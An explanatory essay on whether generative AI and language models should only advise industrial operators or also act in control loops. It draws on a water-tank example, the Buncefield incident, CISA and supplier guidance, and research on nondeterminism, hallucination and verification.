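# Whether generative AI should only advise industrial operators or act in control loops itself

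## How industrial control loops work and where AI can sit in them

Power stations, water works and factories depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment, for example by opening valves and starting motors. Control loops do most of this work without a person, repeatedly measuring a process, comparing it with a target and correcting it. In the last few years, automation vendors have added generative AI, chiefly large language models, to the software around these loops. Engineers, vendors and government agencies disagree about whether a language model should only inform people or also be allowed to change what the equipment does.

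### A tank, a pump and a controller

A control loop can keep the water in a tank at an operator's target level, or setpoint, of 3.0 metres while customers draw from it. A sensor measures the level, and a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer, reads the sensor and sets the speed of the pump that refills the tank. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the general form in its 2023 guide to operational technology (OT) security. Sensors send measurements to a controller, which calculates a correction from its algorithm and setpoints, and actuators such as valves, switches and motors carry it out.

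The PLC works in a repeating scan. It copies the current sensor readings into memory, runs its program on those stored values, and writes the results to its outputs (here, the pump's drive). A scan commonly takes a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds.

The heart of the program is a small piece of arithmetic. Call the setpoint minus the measured level the error, in metres. The simplest rule, proportional control, is then

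pump speed (%) = 40 + 50 × error

where 40% is the speed that balances normal demand and 50 is a gain that an engineer has chosen. At 2.8 metres the error is 0.2, so the pump runs at 50%. At 3.4 metres the error is −0.4 and the pump slows to 20%. If demand rises for good, this rule leaves the level a little low, because the pump only runs faster than 40% while some error remains. Many controllers therefore add an integral term, which grows for as long as the error lasts, and sometimes a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. All three together make up PID control, a standard PLC function.

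One loop can also supply the setpoint for another, as NIST explains, and cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. A supervisory controller for the whole water network might lower the tank's setpoint at night while the PLC keeps running the pump from moment to moment.

### When the level rises too far

At 3.8 metres the formula gives a pump speed of zero. If the level keeps rising past that point, something has failed. Perhaps an operator left the pump in manual mode, or the drive is not responding to commands.

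The operator's screen, or human-machine interface, shows the level and its recent history. An alarm sounds at 3.6 metres, but someone has to notice it and act, for instance by stopping the pump by hand. At 3.9 metres an interlock, a rule in the control system that blocks an unsafe action, stops the pump whatever speed the level calculation gives.

Beyond that, the safety instrumented system serves only to bring the plant to a safe state once the level crosses 4.2 metres. It has its own level sensor, logic and inlet shut-off valve. NIST notes that such systems are often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a fault in one does not disable the other, although some modern designs let the two communicate or combine them in one device.

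The separate system's independence matters because the loop, the alarm and the interlock in this example all use the same sensor. If that sensor sticks at 2.9 metres, the PLC keeps pumping at 45%, the alarm stays silent and the interlock never trips, so only the separate system can still stop the flow.

In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England overflowed after both its level gauge and its separate high-level switch failed, according to the *Buncefield* report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators of major-accident hazards. The tank held 6 million litres and was being filled by pipeline while staff followed the level on a screen. At 03:05 the gauge stuck. The displayed level stayed below all three alarm settings, so no alarm sounded, and the control room staff usually relied on the alarms. The high-level switch should have closed the inlet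 valves, but it didn't work because contractors had installed it without the padlock that kept its check lever in the working position. The tank began to overflow at 05:37, and more than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded shortly after six, injuring over 40 people. An AI model that relied on the stuck gauge would have received the same false reading as the alarms.

### The Purdue model

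Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to sort industrial networks into levels, from the physical equipment at level 0 to the business offices at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* uses the model to map where AI appears. Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published it in December 2025.

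| Level | What sits there | In the tank example | AI uses in CISA's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level sensor, pump | Source of data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection or load balancing |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Operator's screen | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
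| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Pumping schedule, stored level history | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Planning, purchasing | Language models and agents for workflows, combined analysis of plant and office data |

Predictive machine learning models, which forecast or classify from plant data, typically belong at levels 0 to 3 in this scheme. CISA places language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. These placements describe common practice, but a model's network level is a poor guide to its influence, which depends on what happens to its output. For example, a language model on an office computer at level 4 can draft code that an engineer loads onto the PLC at level 1 the same afternoon.

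### Six roles for AI

In anomaly detection, a model learns how pump speed, outflow and level normally move together and raises an alert when that pattern breaks, but a person still has to respond. At Buncefield, such a model could have raised an alert by comparing incoming fuel with the frozen gauge's reading, provided it had the flow data.

In advisory use, the AI gives the operator a recommendation. For example, if the tank's level has swung up and down all night, the operator can ask an assistant why. The assistant searches the alarm log and the pump manual and suggests that a valve may be sticking or the gain may be too high. The operator decides whether the suggestion is right and what to do.

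Engineers use generative AI offline. For example, an engineer who is adding a standby pump asks a model to draft the PLC code that switches to it when the main pump fails. The engineer then reviews the draft, tests it on a simulator and loads it onto an ordinary PLC, which runs the code from then on.

In supervisory use, the AI changes the setpoint of the running process. For example, it might lower the setpoint from 3.0 to 2.6 metres ahead of heavy rain, while the PLC continues to compute the pump speed. Engineers can limit these changes by programming the PLC to reject any setpoint outside 2.0 to 3.4 metres. The arrangement is still advisory if an operator must confirm each new setpoint, but it is closed-loop if the setpoint takes effect automatically.

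In direct control, the AI replaces the PLC's arithmetic. It receives a reading such as "2.8 metres" and returns an output such as "50%". A small predictive network can do this within one PLC scan. A large language model may need seconds, which is far too slow for a motor drive but could work for a large tank whose level takes many minutes to change.

The remaining role is the safety function, where the AI would decide whether the 4.2-metre trip activates. An error here disables the layer meant to catch errors made elsewhere, and CISA almost rules out using language models for it.

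Engineering use, in which AI drafts control code, is neither purely advisory nor direct closed-loop control. A person approves the code once, and the PLC then runs it more than four million times a day at 20 milliseconds a scan, with nobody approving the individual commands. The AI-drafted code therefore runs in a closed loop, but it is fixed by then, whereas a live model works out each answer as the process runs. Because the code is fixed, engineers can read it, test it against a simulated tank and expect the same commands whenever the inputs and the controller's stored values are the same.

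*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes a PLC-coding assistant demonstrated at Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, a German research institute. The assistant works in four steps, which are advice in text, code on request, compilation, and deployment to the controller. The engineer starts the compilation and confirms the deployment. In the demonstration, a single conversation moved from advisory to engineering use. An engineer asked for a new sequence for a small machine that sorts metal discs by colour, then compiled the model's code and loaded it, and the machine began to run it, moving its pneumatic cylinders. The model needed more than the list of input and output signals, so the researchers also had to explain where the disc magazines stood and which way the belt moved. The trial covered one demonstration plant, and a quantitative evaluation is still to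 come.

### Generative and predictive AI

Under a broad definition, AI has been in control loops for decades. CISA counts even ladder logic, the relay-style rules that many PLCs run, as a form of AI that does not learn. The present dispute is only about generative AI.

A predictive model turns measurements into a number or a category. Engineers train it on past plant data to predict, for example, a tank's level ten minutes ahead or the chance that a pump's bearing will fail this month. Its outputs have a fixed form, and after training the same readings normally give the same result. It can still be wrong, particularly if the plant has changed since the training data was collected.

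A generative model produces new material, such as text or program code. A large language model produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. For example, a model completing the sentence "The tank's high-level alarm is at 3." might give "6" a probability of 70%, "5" 20% and "8" 10%. If "6" is correct and the software draws at random in those proportions, about three answers in ten will be wrong.

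Developers usually build in this randomness deliberately, as CISA points out, so that a model does not always give the same response to the same input. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. The model gives each token a raw score z, and the software makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If the figures above hold at T = 1, halving T raises the probability of "6" to about 91%. When T is near zero, the software almost always picks the highest-scoring token, although rounding differences in parallel hardware can still change the choice when the top scores are nearly equal.

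Lowering the temperature does not in itself make a model's answers more accurate. If most of the manuals in the training data put the alarm at 3.5 metres, the model may answer 3.5 every time, even if the plant's PLC has a different setting. Its basic training rewards likely continuations of text, and it does not look up the setting in the PLC as it produces the sentence. The result can be a hallucination, which is a plausible but false statement or value. Vendors try to reduce the problem by feeding the model plant documents and current data along with the question. According to Automation World's *Generative AI Slow Rolls into Industry*, an older trade survey, the assistant from the industrial-software company Aveva also breaks a question into smaller queries to keep the answers grounded. This makes a correct answer more likely but does not guarantee one.

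Many newer products are agents, programs in which a model can also act through software tools. An agent that can only read the tank's history is an adviser, but permission to write setpoints would make it a supervisory controller without any change to the model.

### What is in use in late 2026

Generative AI in plants mostly does advisory and engineering work. In CISA's guidance, nearly all the examples of AI used closer to the equipment are predictive, such as the small models that some modern PLCs run.

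Rockwell Automation, a large American maker of PLCs, has an advisory AI system in service at its Singapore site. Lim's *Rockwell Automation pairs AI with decades of shop floor know-how* (2026) reports that the system gives technicians answers drawn from colleagues' expertise, the site's manufacturing software and the machines' manuals. One employee, an engineering assistant, used to leaf through hundreds of pages to find an error code and its fix. Microsoft published the story on its own news site and Rockwell sells automation, so the story is partly a showcase. IndustryWeek's *Rockwell's Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026) reports that the site's AI ranges from long-established machine learning to new agentic systems.

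ControlRooms, a company in Texas, launched a troubleshooting system for chemical and energy plants on 2 September 2026. Its press release on Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, lists four agents. One detects departures from the normal pattern across thousands of instruments (anomaly detection), one suggests remedies to operators (advisory use), one logs operators' spoken or typed observations, and one drafts the summary for the next shift. The release mentions no agent that changes a setpoint or moves a valve. The company says it is "live at over 30 plants", but the figure may well include plants that run its earlier software, because the company gave it on the day it announced the agents.

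Engineering assistants have been on sale for longer. Kersting and Benndorf cite those that Siemens, Beckhoff and B&R have built into their own programming software. Siemens' assistant explains existing code blocks and writes basic PLC code, according to Automation World, and Emerson saw a use for language models in translating a competitor's control code into its own system's language. Replacing a plant's control system involves a lot of this repetitive work, and Automation World's *Using AI In Large-Scale Control System Migrations* (2026) recommends using AI for it while leaving validation and technical decisions to engineers.

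Rockwell announced FactoryTalk Conductor in October 2026, and it is due to go on sale in the first quarter of 2027. The product is designed to coordinate AI agents for engineering, development and testing. At a conference in Washington that ended on 3 December, Rockwell and the chipmaker NVIDIA showed an agent using it to write PLC code. The agent ran on local hardware, inside security software that blocks access to any file, system or network destination not on an approved list. EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code* notes that the companies gave no results for code quality or safety validation, and that nothing in the demonstration indicated that the code goes onto a live controller automatically.

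## The case for keeping generative AI to advice

People who would keep generative AI to advice mostly accept that it is useful in industrial plants. They object to letting it change a process without a person's approval, especially where a wrong change could hurt someone. Government agencies, equipment suppliers and policy researchers have each published versions of this position, and the limits they propose are narrower than "advice only" suggests.

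### What the government agencies advise

CISA's guidance contains the firmest official statement on the subject, that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Safety here means preventing physical harm, so in the tank example the statement clearly covers the 4.2-metre trip but doesn't cover an ordinary choice of night-time setpoint. More generally, the agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, whether the AI is a language model or predictive machine learning.

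The agencies give several reasons for keeping generative AI to advice. A model can hallucinate and give operators false information. It can drift, losing accuracy as the plant changes and its training data goes out of date. It may respond too slowly for the process. Engineers often can't see why it produced an output, which makes faults hard to diagnose and decisions hard to audit. The agencies call it an open question whether current explanation tools are good enough for operational technology. Staff who rely on AI may also lose the manual skills they need when it fails.

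Most of these reasons don't favour advising over acting. Hallucination and lost skills are problems for an adviser too, and slowness mainly counts against direct control of fast equipment. Later in the guidance, the agencies give a reason that does favour advising, warning that when AI directly influences control, problems "can escalate before operators become aware of them". If an assistant recommends a tank setpoint of 3.9 metres, the level at which the interlock stops the pump, an operator can refuse it. If the assistant writes the setpoint itself, the level starts rising at once, and the operator's first warning may be the alarm at 3.6 metres.

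The guidance is voluntary and doesn't ban AI from control. It includes precautions for AI that updates control logic while the plant runs, such as safety thresholds and alternative sensor readings that bring in a person at predefined points. The agencies also want a way to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. They prefer designs that send data out of the operational technology (OT) network without giving the AI persistent access to it. A model that receives data this way can only advise, because it has no route to the equipment.

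### The suppliers' bright line

Eight months earlier, a group of suppliers had proposed a sharper rule in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group hosted by the International Society of Automation (ISA), a professional body. The briefing is not an official ISA position. The participants included people from ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, along with NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Most of these suppliers already sell AI products, so their proposal to limit such products has some credibility. They also have a commercial interest in clear rules because, according to the briefing, the lack of regulatory guidance makes companies hesitate to invest.

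Under the group's rule, generative AI may not act autonomously in high-consequence control systems. A person, whom the group calls the "command broker", makes the final decision. The permissions depend on how critical the controlled system is:

| Criticality | Generative AI | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Highest, such as safety-related nuclear systems | Guides the operator, takes no autonomous action | May act instead of the operator, including in advanced safety instrumented systems |
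| Middle, with moderate consequences | Suggests specific actions, and the operator decides which to execute | May inform operators and act autonomously |
| Lowest, such as a nuclear site's non-safety equipment | May take limited autonomous actions as a virtual assistant | May act fully autonomously |

The group draws its "bright line" under the top row, but a person still decides in the middle row, so generative AI may act only in the bottom row. The rule is therefore stricter than the position of the line suggests. It is still looser than a general ban, because it lets a language model make some changes to low-criticality equipment on its own.

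The briefing's use of "closed loop" can mislead. A footnote defines a loop as closed when the command broker bases actions on a sensor reading, so a closed loop can include a human. In the term's usual sense, nobody approves the individual changes. The group also doesn't treat human involvement as a guarantee of safety. In one of its invented cases, an operator follows bad AI advice on electric-vehicle charging and overloads a power line.

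The third document, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (2024), is older. In it, Crichton, Ji and colleagues summarised a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held in June 2024. Their background research found no explicit example of generative AI in OT, partly because operators feared errors in critical equipment. They may have missed some examples, because the government reports they relied on often didn't specify which kind of AI a plant was using. They urged caution before adopting newer AI "for sensitive or mission-critical tasks". Their finding about practice is now out of date, since assistants that draft PLC code are on sale. Less dated is their warning that generative systems may fail unexpectedly, because nobody can test the whole range of inputs those systems might receive.

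### Why the same input can give different outputs

The suppliers' main technical objection is nondeterminism. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* says a generative model's action can differ from one cycle to the next "with the same or similar inputs". Engineers have largely solved the problem of different actions from the same inputs, which is separate from the problem of different actions from similar inputs.

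Setting a model's temperature to zero removes the random choice between tokens, but the output can still change between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1230, 4 and 4. From left to right, it gets 1234 after each addition and rounds it to 1230, so the total is 1230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1238, which rounds to 1240. A language model server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software changes the order of addition to suit the batch size. The model's scores for the possible next tokens in one user's answer therefore shift very slightly with how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost tied, this shift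 can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues the answer from a different word.

The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are true. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first repeatable version and 42 with an improved one.

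Such differences matter more when a model can operate software tools. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 188 requests that called for a tool. Two of them (about 1%) produced a different call when only the batching changed. If the tool writes setpoints, a different call means a different command to the plant. Running the model on a private machine, one request at a time, doesn't necessarily help. On one NVIDIA chip, the researchers found that a standard routine gave varying results even then. In one run, a token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough to put another token ahead. The variation disappeared when they switched the routine off.

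Repeatability now slows servers less than it did. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that making one of eleven simultaneous requests repeatable cut a server's total output by 56%, and suggested this might be why people mostly used repeatable modes for debugging and verification. By November, Qi and colleagues had a method that added less than 1% to response times compared with ordinary batching, provided the server keeps its batch size and layout fixed.

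Commercial-grade software is still not always repeatable, however. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of two widely used serving programs in four configurations. With a Llama model, three of the four configurations matched in every comparison. With a Gemma model, all four showed mismatches in the underlying scores. Their own program, which has a computer-checked proof of repeatability, matched in all 5,488 comparisons. So a plant that requires repeatable output can probably get it, as long as it keeps the hardware, software and model version fixed.

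Repeatable output would let engineers replay an incident exactly, and a test result would hold for the exact input they tested. But a live plant rarely produces the same input twice. The level is 2.801 metres instead of 2.800, and the timestamp has changed. With the tank's proportional formula, an engineer knows in advance that an extra millimetre changes the pump speed by 0.05 percentage points. Nobody has a comparable bound for a language model. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists high sensitivity to the prompt among the weaknesses of models that work directly in control loops. Most of the experiments it covers ran in simulation or on small-scale hardware.

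### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

A model that always gives the same output for the same input will also repeat its mistakes, such as a wrong figure for a tank's alarm setting. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues from learning theory that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. The argument also applies to models that reason at length or look up documents, but a plant owner can't use it to estimate how often such errors will happen.

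Some of these errors are very stable. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) describes a Llama model that consistently gives the same wrong answer to a medical question. A sister model's error looks identical on a standard benchmark but is less persistent. Measuring a model's uncertainty won't catch stable errors, because the model isn't uncertain when it makes them. *HACK* (2025) examined cases where models gave a false answer despite having the right knowledge. The models were highly certain in 9% to 43% of these cases, depending on the model and the method.

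Asking a model several times and acting only if the answers agree is a weak safeguard when its wrong answers also tend to agree. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested this by running the same models with their reasoning mode on and off, eight times per problem. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the larger model on a hard multiple-choice science test, the chance rose from 61% to 74%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, which roughly offset this effect, so voting over several answers didn't become worse overall. Still, one reading of the alarm setting from the PLC is better evidence than three matching answers about it from a model.

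Looking up the answer works for a setting, but not for the harder question of what to do when the plant enters a state nobody has seen before.

### Whether anyone can verify untested behaviour

The stronger objection to letting a language model act is that nobody can verify how it will behave on untried inputs. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, can take 10^5000 forms. Most are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to test.

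Engineers can instead test a random sample of inputs. If all n tests pass, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, so 3,000 tests without a failure support a claim of less than one failure in 1,000. This only works if future inputs resemble the tested ones, and the inputs during an emergency may well not.

The objection is strongest against direct control. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), another survey, finds that guarantees are weakest in designs where the model emits actions itself. The objection is much weaker against engineering use, where the model writes code, because engineers can check the code before it runs.

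I think this argument also applies partly to the machine learning that the suppliers would allow to run safety systems, because "deterministic" is the wrong test.

A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, but testing it on some inputs does not show how it will behave on others. The briefing also describes machine learning that keeps adjusting itself in use. With such a system, the network running a month later is not the one that engineers tested. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that neural network verification "remains an open problem", despite years of effort.

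The best reply on the suppliers' behalf is that a small control network takes in and returns only a few numbers, so an engineer can write a requirement as an inequality and sometimes prove that the network meets it for every input in a range. The tank's formula is a simple example, if a floor keeps the pump speed from going below zero. For any level between 3.8 and 4.2 metres, the error is between −0.8 and −1.2, so the formula gives a speed between 0 and −20, which the floor raises to 0. Calculating the speed at the two ends of the range therefore shows that the pump stops at every level in between, including those nobody tested.

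Many verification tools push ranges through a network in much the same way, layer by layer, and the ranges tend to widen as they go. If they become too wide to settle the question, the tool can split the input range into smaller pieces and try again. In the competition, a tool had to prove a stated property or find an input that broke it within a time limit. It earned 10 points for a correct result and lost 150 for an incorrect one. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the winning tool, explains how to use it to certify the stability and safety of a whole control loop, which testing alone can't do.

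These proofs have limits. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2026) notes that exact methods can be hard to scale to deeper networks and to systems with many variables. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), tools that follow the controller and the plant together can cover only a finite period because their approximation errors build up with each step. Other methods give guarantees without a time limit, and researchers have demonstrated one on aircraft collision avoidance.

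So the reply holds for small, fixed networks that have been verified, but not for a large unverified network, even a deterministic one. The suppliers' table puts both in the same column. For a language model that reads and writes free text, nobody knows how to write the inequality.

The suppliers' own history also weakens any demand for complete proof. In the 1990s, American nuclear plants ran certain safety-related controls on circuit boards with logic that engineers could test rigorously. By the early 2010s, small computers running well over 20,000 lines of code had replaced them, and some specialists consider 20,000 lines the upper limit for formal proof. Applicants discussed performance testing as a substitute in their licence applications, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the upgrades. Defenders of an advice-only rule can answer that people wrote that code to a specification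 and can trace a fault to a particular line, which they can't do with a language model's weights. That difference is real, but it is a weaker claim than saying that only conventional controls can be proven correct.

For some of the highest-impact systems, engineers also wrapped the complex controller in a simple logic device that they could test fully. The controller was still as hard to verify as before, but the wrapper limited the effects of its mistakes. Supporters of supervisory AI now propose much the same arrangement for language models. In *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi (2026) reports that a model confined to a short list of permitted actions kept a simulated chemical plant within its limits in all 39 trials.

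## The case for letting AI act within limits

Most supporters of more autonomy in process plants want a language model to act in a supervisory role without human approval of each change, as in Alhazmi's simulation. Conventional controllers and safety trips would stay in place underneath, and few supporters ask for the model to move valves itself.

### Scarce operators and frequent decisions

The most common argument is that plants are running out of experienced people. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) cites an industry estimate that more than 2.1 million American manufacturing jobs could go unfilled by 2030. The estimate is several years old and covers all of manufacturing, so it is weak evidence about control rooms. Vendors still use the figure, as Siemens did in a keynote covered by OEM Magazine (*Siemens*).

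Vyas and Mercangöz point out that operators get little practice with rare faults and often have to respond from memory while dealing with dozens of alarms. This is a real problem, but good advisory software would also help, by giving whoever is on shift the expertise they may lack. The problem doesn't by itself show that the software should act.

The argument for letting generative AI act is that some decisions come too often or too fast for a person to approve. Frequency is the stronger reason, because a person who has to approve hundreds of small changes a day will either approve them without reading them or stop approving them. Speed is a weaker reason for language models, which may need several seconds to answer, so most decisions that are too fast for an operator are also too fast for them.

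### AI that already runs cooling systems

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google and DeepMind built in 2016 to recommend cooling settings to staff at Google's data centres. According to Packt Hub, putting the recommendations into practice took too much operator effort. In August 2018 the companies announced that a new version was controlling the cooling directly, under the operators' supervision.

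ITWeb reports that the new system took a snapshot from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the one with the lowest predicted use among those that met a set of safety constraints. The data centre's local control system then verified the actions. If a person had been required to approve each decision, they would have had to review 288 a day.

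Google and DeepMind said autonomous control brought a 12% improvement at first and around 30% after nine months, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*. They had credited the earlier machine-learning work, which advised operators, with a 40% cut in cooling energy. These figures describe different systems, so they don't show that advice saved more energy than autonomy.

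DeepMind and Google later tried reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions, on other people's buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports live experiments with Trane Technologies, which supplies building controls, where the controller cut energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at another. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the first site was a university's chiller plant and the second was a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The survey also reports that the savings were measured against Trane's existing rule-based controller, and that the new controller met the comfort limits about as often.

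The same survey describes the Trane work as two field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout. It also does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because the public evidence may equally fit a controller that predicts and optimises. That label matters less here than the fact that a learned model changed the settings of working equipment without anyone approving each change.

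The cooling systems show that AI can run some industrial equipment, but they don't settle the matter for language models, which the suppliers' rule already treats differently. The cooling systems predicted energy use, which engineers could later check against the meter. A language model that proposes a setpoint in text may give a persuasive reason for it without having calculated anything comparable. Cooling also leaves minutes between decisions, and a poor choice usually does no worse than waste electricity. Language models can still use the same arrangement, in which a local controller checks each action and keeps running if the model stops.

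### What the vendors are asking for

Vendors' public statements are more modest than the word "autonomy" suggests. Emerson, which supplies control systems to power stations, comes closest to proposing generative AI in control. In POWER Magazine's *Generative AI at the Edge*, Emerson vice president Rick Kephart suggests running small models on local hardware at the control layer, each tuned to particular equipment such as one make of gas turbine. He expects them to be most useful in abnormal conditions, when several simultaneous failures make it hard for the base control system to cope. He also acknowledges that models can hallucinate and that it is difficult to see how they reach their answers.

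Conventional control most needs help when several things fail together, but that is also when a model is hardest to trust, because plants have few records of such failures to train or test it on.

Emerson's current products are advisory. *From Cloud to Control Layer* (2025), a company blog post about Kephart's article, ends by recommending Emerson's Virtual Advisor. The product page *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?* says the AI works alongside the control loop and doesn't directly control the plant. Emerson is adding agents for work such as start-up sequences and alarm management, with "full human oversight".

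Siemens Energy takes a similar position. (Larson (2026), in *Siemens Energy Will Shed the Siemens Name, Rebrand as Omterra*, reports that it is a separate company from Siemens and plans to rename itself Omterra.) In *No Boots on Deck?*, another vendor-written article, Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, argues that an algorithm whose answer varies slightly each time may suit a report but is a risk in a process plant. Koch wants operators to keep final authority and calls fully autonomous operation a long-term vision.

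Koch's example is Yggdrasil, an oil and gas development more than 150 kilometres off Norway, where Aker BP plans to start production in 2027. Staff on shore will run its three platforms, two of them normally unmanned, and the eventual aim is to start everything with one button. A wrong step in restarting the pumps and compressors can mean a week of lost production. Even so, the AI he describes for the site raises alerts, ranks actions and drafts shift plans. The platforms can be operated remotely with people in Stavanger still making the decisions.

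*Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), sponsored content from MIT Technology Review Insights and the industrial-software company AVEVA, describes AI that makes constant small adjustments to keep a plant running well. But in the same piece, AVEVA's product chief, Rob McGreevy, expects AI to work mostly in an advisory mode for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy only for narrow, highly repetitive tasks. He calls this "supervisory" because a human sits in the middle, though control researchers use the term to mean nearly the opposite.

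The article describes a real change in the operator's job. People would spend less time approving individual routine actions and more time setting the limits within which the AI may act. It also cites a 2026 survey in which 66% of manufacturers were using or planning to use agentic AI in their operations. That figure doesn't separate current use from planned use, or agents that write reports from agents that change setpoints.

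The three vendors mostly sell or predict AI that advises operators, and they present autonomy as something to reach gradually. The detailed argument for letting a language model act comes from researchers.

### A slow supervisor above a fast controller

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, September 2026) describes the design that most of this research shares. A conventional controller adjusts the equipment many times a second. Every few seconds or minutes, a language model reads measurements, logs and instructions and chooses the controller's parameters, such as its setpoint. The controller uses the latest parameters until new ones arrive.

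Their mathematics treats the model as an imperfect source of settings. Let t_k be the time of the model's kth call and θ(t_k) the setting it returns. Then

θ(t_k) = θ* + δ

where θ* is the ideal setting at that moment and δ is the model's error. The next step is to assume that large errors are rare:

P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the error, ε is any threshold an engineer cares about, and β(ε) is the highest probability that one call will miss by more than that. Finally,

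‖Δκ‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

where κ is the controller's rule for turning measurements into commands, Δκ is the change in the command that the model's error causes, and L measures how strongly the controller responds to a change in its settings.

The controller of the 3-metre water tank had a gain of 50, so L is 50 percentage points per metre. Suppose the ideal setpoint before heavy rain is 2.6 metres and the model writes 2.8. Then δ is 0.2 metres, and the pump runs 10 percentage points faster than it should. At normal demand the level eventually settles 0.2 metres too high, which is undesirable but stable. If engineers could show that β(0.2) was 0.001, a model called every five minutes would exceed this error on average at most about twice a week.

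The scheme is attractive because control engineers already have methods for similar problems in loops that run over unreliable networks. A model that takes five seconds to answer is like a slow sensor, because its answer reflects the plant as it was five seconds ago. A failed call is like a lost packet, because no new setpoint arrives. The PLC then keeps the old one, which is fine unless conditions have changed.

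A controller can detect a lost packet, but it accepts a hallucinated setpoint because the setpoint arrives on time and in the right format. Du and Chan therefore model the hallucination as a disturbance, an unwanted influence on the process such as a sudden rise in demand. If the model's errors stay below the largest disturbance the inner loop can absorb, the plant stays within a band around its ideal behaviour. The band widens as the possible error grows and as the time between the model's calls increases.

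They call this "a design template, not a theorem", and it works only if the errors have a limit. Nobody has yet established a general limit, and it can't be derived from the model's own probabilities, because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. One candidate is conformal prediction, which uses a model's record on past cases to decide when the model should hand a decision over. It shares the weakness of random testing, since an unusual fault may not resemble any past case. Du and Chan find almost no formal stability proofs for systems with a language model in the loop.

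They don't regard the supervisory role as permanent, though. They think it reflects what engineers can prove today, and that a faster model with a known error limit could control equipment more directly if a certified safety filter could still override its commands.

### Seven and a half seconds

A smaller, faster-filling tank shows why the model sits above the controller. If the level is at 80% and rising by 2 percentage points a second, it will reach the 95% safety trip in 15 ÷ 2 = 7.5 seconds.

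A PLC with a 100-millisecond scan runs its program 75 times in those 7.5 seconds, so it can start slowing the pump almost at once and correct itself as the level responds. A language model that takes 5 seconds to answer can respond only once before the trip. Its answer is based on a reading of 80%, but by then the level is at 90% and the pump has 2.5 seconds left to stop.

If the level rose by 2 points a minute instead, the same model could give 90 answers before the trip.

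Suppose this tank's PLC also has a clamp that accepts only setpoints from 40% to 70%. If the model writes 400%, perhaps because it dropped a decimal point, the clamp rejects the value and the setpoint doesn't change.

Suppose a storm is about to raise the tank's level by 35 percentage points because water will enter faster than the outlet can remove it. The right setpoint is 45%, which would let the level peak at 80%, but the model misreads the forecast and writes 65%. The clamp accepts this value because it is within the permitted range, even though the storm would then take the tank to 100%. The trip prevents an overflow by shutting the inlet at 95%, but the plant loses its inflow at a bad moment. A setpoint that is too low, such as 40%, may not set off any trip, but it could leave firefighters short of water.

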